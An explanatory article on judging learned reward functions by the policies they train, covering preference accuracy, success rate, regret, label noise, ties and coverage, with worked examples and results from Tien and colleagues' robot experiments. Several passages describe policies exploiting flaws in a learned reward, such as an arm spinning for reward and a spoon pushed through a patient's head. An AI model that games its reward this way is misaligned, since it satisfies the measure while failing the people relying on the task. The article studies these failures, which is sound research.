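# Judging a learned reward function by the policy it trains

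## What a learned reward is and the two ways to score it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over time it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces this number, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Researchers instead fit a rule to data, most often a record of which of two behaviours people preferred. The fitted rule is called a learned reward. It is a function, usually a neural network, that scores the program's states and actions.

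Researches use learned rewards to train simulated robots and, on a much larger scale, language models. There are two ways to check whether a learned reward is good. One is to take pairs of behaviours that were not used to fit the reward and count how often it gives the higher score to the one a judge preferred. The other is to train an agent on the reward and measure how well the agent does the task. The second check takes much more compute than the first, and the two can lead to different conclusions about the same reward.

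### A robot arm and a drawer

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. One of them, opening a drawer, can illustrate all the basic terms.

The program that controls the arm is the *agent*. At every time step it receives a *state*, a description of the scene in 39 numbers that include the position of the gripper, how far open its fingers are and where the drawer handle is. The agent responds with an *action*, which in Meta-World is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three of them move the gripper and the fourth sets the force of its fingers. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions based on the state. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over actions given the state, so the agent may act differently when it sees the same scene again. An *episode* is one attempt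 at the task, which starts from a random position and ends after a fixed number of steps.

The *reward* for one step of drawer opening is

$$R = 5\,(L_{\text{drawer}} + L_{\text{grip}}).$$

$L_{\text{drawer}}$ equals 1 when the handle is within 2 cm of its target position and decays towards 0 as the distance grows. $L_{\text{grip}}$ does the same for the distance between the gripper and the handle, with a tighter tolerance. Each step therefore earns between 0 and 10 points. This is the task's true reward, meaning the one its designers wrote.

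The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, and the quantity they try to raise is the expected return of the policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. The formula doesn't depend on where $r_t$ came from, so a researcher can replace the true reward with a learned one and the algorithm will run exactly as before. It will then raise the learned reward whether or not the drawer opens.

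### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The drawer task has a hand-written reward because the simulator has exact coordinates for everything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is unclear how to write one. People can still recognise a well-scrambled egg. They are also much better at comparing two attempts than at scoring each one consistently, so Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons.

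The procedure starts from recordings of the agent's own behaviour. A program cuts out short segments, one or two seconds long in the experiments, and shows a judge two at a time. One segment might show the gripper closing on the handle and pulling, while the other shows it drifting above the cabinet. The judge picks one, calls it a tie, or marks the two as impossible to compare, in which case the pair is discarded. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average pair.

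The judge can also be a program, called a simulated teacher, that adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the one with the larger total. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also includes versions that make deliberate errors. A simulated teacher answers instantly, and the researcher can check the results against the true reward, which the agent never sees.

The next step is to turn choices into scores. The network assigns a reward $\hat r$ to every step, and adding these up over a segment gives totals $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the totals to the judge's choice. It assumes that the odds of preferring a segment grow exponentially with its lead:

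$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R_A}}{e^{\hat R_A} + e^{\hat R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_A - \hat R_B)}}.$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the network means choosing its weights so that these probabilities match the judge's choices as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy, here called the preference loss:

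$$\text{loss} = -\big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big],$$

where $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$ if the judge chose A, the reverse if the judge chose B, and both are one half for a tie.

Suppose the network gives segment A a total of 3 and segment B a total of 1. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88. If the judge chose A, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$. If the judge chose B, it is $-\ln 0.12 \approx 2.13$, about 17 times as large. The correction to A's lead over B is proportional to the gap between label and prediction, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Pairs that the network already predicts well therefore hardly change it, and most of the fitting comes from pairs it gets wrong.

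The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, so totals of 103 and 101 also give 0.88. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward. To handle this, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on it. They also assumed that a human judge answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the 0.88 to about 0.84 and keeps every predicted probability at or above 0.05, so the loss from one careless click is at most about 3.

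Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy on the learned reward. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience and so needs fewer attempts. In both *PEBBLE* and the 2017 work, reward learning and policy learning alternate or overlap. As the policy improves, its new behaviour supplies new segments for the judge to compare, and those comparisons change the reward.

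### Accuracy, success rate and regret

*Preference accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs in which the learned reward gives the preferred behaviour the higher total. If it orders 170 of 200 pairs correctly, its accuracy is 85%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more general definition for language models, in which each example has one preferred answer and several rejected ones, and counts as correct only if the preferred answer scores higher than all the others. The two definitions are the same when there is only one rejected answer.

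Whoever is fitting the reward can use this figure as soon as the fitting ends. A team with ten candidate networks can rank them without training any policies. Shang and colleagues say a main reason for the figure's popularity is that it requires only labels, so nobody has to know the true reward.

*Success rate* is the share of test episodes that meet a task's success condition. If the arm opens the drawer in 41 of 50 test episodes, the success rate is 82%. A success rate is hard to interpret without its condition, because conditions vary. For the Meta-World drawer, the handle must end up within 3 cm of its goal. *ManiSkill2* (2023) requires a drawer to be open to at least 90% of its range and at rest, and *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts a Meta-World episode as a success only if the condition holds at the last step.

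Yu, Quillen and colleagues introduced success conditions because the size of the reward does not directly show whether a policy succeeds. Under the drawer formula, for example, a policy that grips the handle and then stays put collects the full $L_{\text{grip}}$ term, at least 5 points out of 10, on every remaining step. It can finish with around half the maximum return and a success rate of zero.

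Anyone who has to use the robot or compare complete training methods wants the success rate. It can be measured only after a full training run, and only for tasks where a person or a program can recognise completion.

*Regret* is the true return lost by using the trained policy $\hat\pi$ in place of the best one, $\pi^*$:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi),$$

with both returns computed under the true reward. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) uses a definition of this form, where "best" means the best within a fixed class of policies. If the best drawer policy earns 4,500 points in an episode and the trained one earns 3,600, the regret is 900. Whether 900 is a lot depends on the task, so *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) divides regret by the range of utility that was available.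 If the worst drawer policy earned nothing, the trained policy would have lost 20% of the range.

Regret suits theorists and builders of simulated benchmarks because they have the true reward needed to compute it. Outside simulation, the true reward is rarely available, and if it were, there would be much less reason to learn one. Even in simulation, the best policy is usually unknown, so for walking tasks Lee and colleagues' *B-Pref* divides the policy's average return by that of a policy trained on the true reward. In the drawer example, this ratio would be 80% if training on the true reward happened to find the best policy. But the denominator is only the return one algorithm reached, so the ratio can exceed 100%. With 1,400 simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better on simulated robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned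 reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually leads to success.

### Does one score imply the others?

Learning from comparisons is an older idea, but Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to modern neural networks in 2017, and they judged the learned reward by the agent trained on it. The agent never saw the true reward on the eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, but they plotted how much of it the agent collected. With 700 labels, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robotics tasks. Lee, Smith and Abbeel also judged by the agent in 2021, plotting success rates for six Meta-World tasks. For language models, testing a reward this way means training a new model for every candidate reward. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the ultimate test of a learned reward, but prohibitively expensive.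 *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes accuracy on a fixed set of preferences as the common practice for language models, and in 2026 Shang and colleagues still call ranking accuracy the primary metric.

The practice is sound only if high accuracy implies a high success rate and low regret. One reason to expect this is that, in a task without chance events, a learned reward that put every possible pair of episodes in the same order as the true reward would also have the same best episode. But accuracy is measured only on pairs taken from recorded behaviour, while training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, recorded or not. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this point for language models. During training the learned reward scores only the current policy's own outputs, so accuracy measured on very different outputs may mislead.

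In one variant of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The learned reward captured only part of the true one. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

A reward with mediocre accuracy could also produce a perfectly good policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a good policy often does not need a perfectly accurate reward, and Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that some errors in a reward even speed up learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025), an accuracy benchmark for language-model rewards, takes the middle position that good accuracy is necessary for strong training results but does not guarantee them.

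The trained policy is also an imperfect measure of the reward behind it. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn that policy results depend on the training algorithm and on randomness in the environment as well. If a robot arm fails to open a drawer, the cause may be a bad training run rather than a bad reward.

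## Computing preference accuracy, and what the number leaves open

A learned reward function's preference accuracy depends on how the researcher chooses the held-out pairs, how they treat ties and how many labels are wrong. Even a carefully computed figure is weak evidence about the policy that training will produce.

### Holding out whole trajectories

A *trajectory* is the full record of states and actions from one episode, and the same trajectory usually appears in many pairs. Sixty trajectories, for example, make 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs, with each trajectory in 59 of them. If a researcher holds out a random fifth of these pairs for testing, each trajectory in the test set also appears in about 47 training pairs. A network could then memorise one score per trajectory and order nearly every held-out pair correctly without learning what makes one behaviour better than another.

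Computational biologists have the same problem when they predict which drugs bind to which proteins, because each drug appears in many drug–protein pairs. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, tested baselines based only on how often each drug or protein had a positive label. Under the usual random splits, these baselines did about as well as the leading models. When every drug and protein in the test set had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, the baselines fell close to chance.

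The remedy for learned rewards is to split the trajectories into training and test sets before forming pairs. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards for simulated robots on up to 52,326 pairs and tested them on the 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories. If the judge compares short segments, all segments from one trajectory belong in the same set, because neighbouring segments can be almost identical.

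Splitting this way after the comparisons have been collected leaves few pairs for testing. If trajectories were paired at random and a fifth of the trajectories are held out, only 4% of the pairs have both members in the test group, while 64% have both in the training group and 32% have one in each. Of 1,000 labelled pairs, about 40 remain for testing, so it is better to split the trajectories first and then ask the judge for comparisons within each group. The mixed pairs can still be useful. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows a scheme by Park and Marcotte that scores test pairs separately according to whether the training data included both members, one or neither. A large gap between these scores is a sign of memorisation.

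The test pairs are also not independent, because each trajectory appears in many of them. If all 1,770 pairs were independent, an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. But the pairs come from only 60 trajectories, so a scoring error on one trajectory can make up to 59 pairs wrong together. A researcher can get a more realistic range by resampling whole trajectories with replacement many times and recomputing the accuracy each time.

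### Ties

A neural network almost never gives two segments exactly the same total reward, so it cannot be right about a tied pair unless the researcher defines a predicted tie. Ties are fairly common where rewards are rare. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, two segments often both earned zero, and the simulated teacher then labeled the pair a tie.

Suppose 40 of 200 test pairs are ties and the reward orders 136 of the other 160 correctly. Its accuracy is 85% if the researcher drops the ties, 78% if each tie counts as half right, and 68% if each tie counts as an error. The simplest practice is to drop the ties and report how many there were.

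Dropping ties hides whether the reward gives similar totals to segments that the judge considers equal. To check this, the researcher can choose a small margin on separate validation data and treat any smaller difference in totals as a predicted tie, so that each pair has three possible answers. *Ties Matter* (2023), which evaluates automatic metrics for machine translation, takes this approach. It also reports precision and recall for ties separately, because overall accuracy can hide poor results on whichever class is rarer.

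Ties affect the fitting too. The Bradley–Terry model reserves no probability for a tie, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses how this mismatch biases the estimated strength of preferences. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older extensions that fill the gap. In the one by Rao and Kupper, from 1967, a segment has to overcome a handicap $\alpha$ to win:

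$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d - \alpha)}},$$

where $d$ is A's lead in total reward. The formula for B is the same with $-d$ in place of $d$, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a tie has a probability of 24% when the totals are equal and 11% when one segment leads by 2.

### Loss and label noise

Accuracy depends only on which segment gets the higher total, while the preference loss also depends on the size of the lead. For example, two networks might each order 90 of 100 pairs correctly. If the first always scores one segment 2 points above the other, its average loss is 0.9 × 0.127 + 0.1 × 2.127 ≈ 0.33. If the second always uses a gap of 6 points, its average loss is about 0.60, not far below the 0.69 it would get by giving each segment a 50% chance. The second network's loss is higher because it is far too confident, which makes its ten mistakes large.

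This is a good reason to report the loss beside the accuracy. Christiano and colleagues adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Two losses are comparable only if both calculations assume the judge answers at random equally often. The size of the gaps between scores also matters later, when the policy is trained, because soft actor-critic weighs the reward against a bonus for random actions.

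Wrong labels put a ceiling on accuracy. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, a reward that orders a share $a$ of the pairs correctly will have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon.$$

With 10% of labels flipped, a kind of noise that Tien and colleagues simulated, a perfect reward scores 90% and a reward that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The flipped labels also limit how low the loss can go. The minimum here is about 0.33, so the first of the two networks above could hardly do better.

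Human errors are more likely when two segments have similar true rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks the better segment 88% of the time when its true reward is higher by 2, but only 62% of the time when it is higher by 0.5. On a test set with equal numbers of these two kinds of pairs, even the true reward would match the judge's choices only 75% of the time. The same reward function can therefore score much higher on a test set with easier pairs.

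A researcher can estimate the ceiling by showing some pairs to two judges. If each judge independently errs 10% of the time, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. So 82% agreement suggests a ceiling of 90%, provided that the errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. With a simulated teacher, the researcher doesn't need this estimate, because they can test against error-free labels even if the training labels had errors.

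### High accuracy and a policy that fails

Suppose a robot arm has to reach a target, and a researcher has 1,000 trajectories of three kinds.

| Behaviour | Trajectories | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target | 495 | 10 | 9 |
| Stalls | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| Spins | 5 | −5 | 40 |

The learned reward correctly orders all 495 × 500 = 247,500 pairs of a reaching and a stalling trajectory. It misorders every pair of a spinning trajectory and one of another kind, but there are only 5 × 995 = 4,975 of these. Its accuracy over all pairs of different kinds is 98%.

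If training works, a policy trained to maximise this reward will spin in every episode. Its learned return is 40, compared with 9 for reaching, but its true return is −5. The regret is 15, more than if the policy did nothing. The numbers are invented, but Tien and colleagues did train a simulated arm that spun like this.

The preference loss would reveal the problem here. The reward scores spinning 31 above reaching and 39 above stalling, and these errors raise the average loss to 0.69, no better than a coin toss. But this only works if the test set contains a spinning trajectory. If it consists of 60 trajectories drawn from the same source, there is a 74% chance that none of them spins, in which case the accuracy is 100% and the loss is almost zero. If the training data also contained no spinning, that would explain why the reward is so wrong about it.

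### Low accuracy and the right optimum

Suppose ten trajectories have true returns of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The learned reward gives the best trajectory its correct value of 10 but reverses the other nine, so that the second best gets 1 and the worst gets 9. Of the 45 pairs, it ranks the nine that include the best trajectory correctly and the other 36 incorrectly. Its accuracy is therefore 20%, far worse than guessing, but a policy that maximises it still picks the best trajectory and has no regret.

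However, a learner may struggle to find the best trajectory, because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by small changes. If a policy started around the fifth-best trajectory, its learned reward would rise as it moved to the sixth, the seventh and eventually the worst. It would stay there unless it came across the best trajectory by chance.

Such a reward can also fail if the task changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

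### A constant that comparisons do not reveal

Comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the reward's zero point, so adding 0.2 to the learned reward at every step changes neither the accuracy nor the loss. But the addition can completely change the trained policy if the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts.

Suppose finishing the task at step 50 earned a total of 20 and ended the episode, while hovering near the target for all 200 steps earned nothing. With the extra 0.2 per step, and no discounting, finishing earns 20 + 50 × 0.2 = 30 and hovering earns 200 × 0.2 = 40, so the best policy under the new reward never finishes. Any constant above about 0.13 per step has this effect.

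A negative constant can be just as harmful. At −0.5 per step, finishing at step 50 gives a total reward of −5. If a fall also ends the episode, falling at step 5 gives −2.5, so falling becomes the better choice.

The problem disappears if all episodes have the same length, because every policy then gets the same bonus. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments for a different reason, which was that ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals information about the task. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They also rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero, which fixes the constant only by convention, and zero is not guaranteed to be the right mean for a task whose episodes can end early. Comparisons between segments of different lengths would provide some information about the constant if judges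 do add up reward over time.

### How regret depends on errors in the reward

A short derivation shows which errors matter. Write $J$ for the expected return under the true reward and $\hat J$ for the expected return under the learned one. As before, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the trained one. Adding and subtracting the learned returns of both policies gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

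If training worked perfectly, $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned return of any policy, so the middle bracket is zero or negative. Leaving it out gives an upper bound:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,|r_t - \hat r_t|\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,|\hat r_t - r_t|\Big].$$

Regret is at most the average reward error over the best policy's behaviour plus the average over the trained policy's behaviour. If the trained policy falls short of the highest possible return under the learned reward, the bound grows by the shortfall.

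In the spinning example, the three brackets are 10 − 9 = 1, 9 − 40 = −31 and 40 − (−5) = 45. They sum to the regret of 15, and the bound is 46. In the example with ten trajectories, both policies choose the best trajectory, where the learned reward has no error, so the bound is zero despite the 36 wrong pairs. Adding a constant to every step makes the bound larger than it needs to be, because the bound uses absolute values. With signed errors and episodes of equal length, the constant would cancel between the two averages.

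The researcher measures accuracy on the preference data, but neither average is taken over that data. *Coverage* describes how well the data represent a policy's behaviour. If nothing occurs more than $K$ times as often under the policy as in the data, the average error over the policy's behaviour is at most $K$ times the average error over the data.

In the spinning example, the average error over the 1,000 trajectories is 1.22. Reaching makes up about half of them, so $K$ is about 2 for the best policy. Spinning makes up 0.5% of the data and 100% of the trained policy's behaviour, so $K$ is 200 for the trained policy. This guarantees only that the trained policy's error is below 244. The actual error of 45 is well below that, but the guarantee is useless when the best possible return is 10. If the data contained no spinning at all, $K$ would be infinite.

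Gleave and colleagues prove a regret bound that contains such a $K$ and requires the data to cover the best policies under both rewards. Sampling every possible transition equally often guarantees that $K$ is finite, but it may be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 40,000 for four actions and 100 states.

Covering the best policy's behaviour is often feasible, for example by including good demonstrations, but the trained policy's behaviour is harder to cover because nobody knows what it will be until training is over. Training also favours behaviour that the learned reward overrates, so the policy tends to end up where the reward's errors matter most.

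### Good estimates, bad policies and pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this problem can persist however many comparisons the researcher collects. They start with a simple setting in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. The fitting procedure finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed labels most likely, which is the same as minimising the preference loss.

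For each pair in the data, the error is the estimated lead of one action over the other minus the true lead. The first result is that the root mean square of these errors shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. Because this average covers only the pairs in the data, the weight on a feature can be completely wrong without affecting it if the compared actions never differ in that feature.

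They then construct a case with four actions in which the estimate is good and the policy is bad. Two features matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of actions 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature, and one comparison of actions 2 and 3, which differ only in the first.

| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward if action 2 beats action 3 |
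|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Action 3 is better than action 2, but the noisy judge picks action 2 with a probability of 27%. When that happens, the only evidence about the first feature is misleading. The fit raises that feature's weight to the limit that Zhu and colleagues place on the size of the weights, which gives the values in the last column. The policy then takes action 1 instead of action 4 and loses 1.0. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 do not help because they contain no information about the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret stays above 0.1 for every $n$ greater than 1.

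The usual checks would not detect this. With 10,000 comparisons, the one bad pair adds only about 0.02 to the root mean square error. Nearly all held-out pairs would be of actions 1 and 2, which the learned reward puts in the right order, so its accuracy would be as high as the noise in the labels allows. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, Zhu and colleagues also found that the estimation error shrank as the data grew, but the policy did not become good.

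Their solution is a pessimistic estimate. The researcher keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, rather than just one, and scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these sets gives it. The researcher then chooses the policy with the highest score. This amounts to subtracting a penalty from the ordinary learned value, with a larger penalty for policies whose features the data cover poorly.

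In the example, the true weights are very likely among those the researcher keeps. The worst-case value of action 1 is then at most its true value of −0.9, whatever the result of the single comparison of actions 2 and 3. Action 4 depends only on the second feature, which the data cover well, so its penalty shrinks as $n$ grows. With enough comparisons, the pessimistic policy takes action 4.

The derivation of the regret bound shows why this works in general. Replace the learned return $\hat J$ with the pessimistic one. The middle bracket is still zero or negative because the policy maximises the pessimistic return. The last bracket, which was 45 in the spinning example, is now zero or negative as well, because a worst-case value does not exceed the true value. Only the first bracket is left, and it concerns the best policy. Leaving out constants, Zhu and colleagues' bound is

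$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \times \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\phi(s,\pi^*(s)) - v\big]\big\|.$$

$\phi$ stands for the features, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the compared actions differed in each feature. The last factor is large when the data cover the best policy poorly. With 10,000 comparisons and $v$ set to zero, it is about 1 for action 4, while the same expression for action 2 is 100. The vector $v$ is a reference point, and Zhu and colleagues suggest setting it to the most common feature vector in the data. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so a penalty on absolute values could be unnecessarily large.

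With pessimism, the data must cover good behaviour but not every bad behaviour the agent might discover. The result extends to comparisons of whole trajectories, but the researcher must then know how the environment responds to actions.

The theory is much weaker for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for non-linear rewards contains a term that does not vanish as the amount of data grows, and they note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a network. They consider offline reinforcement learning methods, and penalties that keep a language model close to its original behaviour during training, to be practical substitutes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* develops two related methods, one that maximises the worst-case reward and one that stops training before the true return begins to fall. But a penalty does not always work. When Tien and colleagues penalised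 a policy for moving away from the training data, the policy exploited the penalty too and performed even worse.

Another option is to improve the coverage. Zhu and colleagues point out that their analysis also helps identify which comparisons to collect next, namely those between actions whose differences the data cover poorly. In the four-action example, the researcher could ask for 25 comparisons of actions 2 and 3 instead of one. The chance that the worse action wins most of them is below 1%, compared with 27% for a single comparison.

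## Rewards that predict preferences well and train failing policies

Zhu and colleagues designed their four-action example to fail. Tien and colleagues looked for the same failure in simulated robots, with tens of thousands of comparisons and error-free labels, and found it in all three of their main tasks. They call a reward *misidentified* when it predicts held-out preferences well but a policy trained on it performs poorly under the true reward. They mainly attribute this to *causal confusion*, where the network bases its scores on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data.

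### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. The true reward consists of a penalty for distance from the target and a penalty for the torque applied at the joints. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoon with pieces of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a given spot on a person's arm.

For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then ran it with a fixed chance of taking a random action at each step. They varied this chance from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, so the trajectories ranged from expert behaviour to pure noise. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, and they used the true reward to label every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. Two smaller datasets had 780 and 7,140 comparisons.

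The reward network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and its inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward. Once it was fitted, a new policy trained on it for one million steps. The training method was soft actor-critic for Reacher and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's experience, for the other two tasks. Tien and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds and compared them with policies trained on the true reward. With the largest dataset, they found:

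| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

The networks' accuracy on the training pairs was between 0.954 and 0.987, about the same as on the test pairs, so they had not just memorised their data. But the test was probably easy. If the 60 test trajectories were spread evenly over the six noise levels, 85% of the test pairs compared trajectories with different amounts of noise, and a network can rank an expert's trajectory above a random policy's without capturing much of the task.

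More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with the smallest dataset to 44% and then 60%, but it hardly helped in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, between the smallest and largest datasets, accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966 and success rose from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

To find out what the networks had learned, Tien and colleagues computed how much a small change in each input would change the learned reward at every step of an episode. They also checked how widely each input varied.

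In Reacher, the learned reward rose slightly with the angular velocity of both joints, which the true reward does not include. An error this small can be almost undetectable in the preference data. As a hypothetical example, suppose the network adds 0.01 points per unit of velocity. If velocities in the data differ by 10 units, the error adds a difference of 0.1 points per step, which seldom changes which trajectory gets the higher total. But a policy that spins at 500 units gains 5 points per step. The actual trained arm folded up and spun very fast, at speeds absent from the preference data. The learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, so folding was advantageous only because of the added reward for spinning.

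The learned reward also wrongly increased with distance to the target along one axis and with torque at the second joint, although the true reward penalises torque.

In Feeding, let $x$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimetres. The true reward contains a term like $-|x|$, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth, but the learned reward had something closer to $-x$. In all successful trajectories the spoon approached from the front, where $x$ is positive and the two terms are equal. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the true term is −10 but the learned one is +10, higher than the 0 it gives for feeding the patient. The policy therefore moved the spoon into the head and beyond it.

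In Itch Scratching, the learned reward put too much weight on the actions of two joints. The last section of the arm turned in circles while the tool stayed near the itch.

### Why Tien and colleagues blame the reward

Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward to check whether bad training was to blame. If it were, the failing policy would have scored poorly under the learned reward too. In Reacher, the spinning policy scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. The corresponding scores were 277 and 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in Itch Scratching. In all three tasks the failing policy scored higher than the good one, so better training on the learned reward would not have favored the good one.

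The same comparison gave a different result for HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run. With the largest dataset, the accuracy on validation pairs was 0.997, but the success rate was only 33%, against 86% with the true reward. The learned reward gave 816 to the good policy and 191 to the one trained on it, so the low success rate came from training, which had failed to find a comparable policy. With the smallest dataset, the reward was misidentified, and it scored the good policy below one with less than half its true return. Tien and colleagues think more data was enough to fix this in HalfCheetah because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

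### What made the rewards better or worse

*Irrelevant inputs.* Eight of the 13 numbers that described a state and action in Reacher had no effect on the true reward. Performance worsened almost linearly with the number of these distractors in the input. Removing all of them improved performance greatly but raised test accuracy only slightly. Removing distractors brought no such benefit in Feeding, because there the network had learned the wrong function of an input that the true reward does use, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

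Tien and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish the preference data from the policy's behaviour, and used it to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Removing distractors lowered the divergence from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding.

*Noisy labels.* They next had the judge make errors with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. The policies got worse, and a larger dataset made them worse still. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced lower true returns and success rates than rewards fitted on less data with an accuracy of 0.985. The reason is unclear, but it is unlikely to be a higher error rate, because the share of wrong labels was almost the same in the medium and large datasets (2.7% and 2.9%).

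Noise did more damage when distractors were present. In Feeding, it raised the KL divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors and from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

*Hidden causes.* The standard version of Feeding does not include the food among its inputs. A policy trained on the true reward can still learn to feed the patient, but a reward network given these inputs cannot learn how the reward depends on the food. The policy trained on the learned reward brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food. The network also gave weight to a joint angle and two parts of the action that do not affect the true reward. The KL divergence was 45.7, about ten times its value when the network received the missing inputs.

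Larger reward networks did not reliably improve performance. Only Feeding with the largest dataset improved steadily as the network grew. In Reacher, performance rose and then fell below that of the smallest network, and on small datasets larger networks did worse. This was one of the few comparisons in which validation accuracy tended to agree with the policy's performance.

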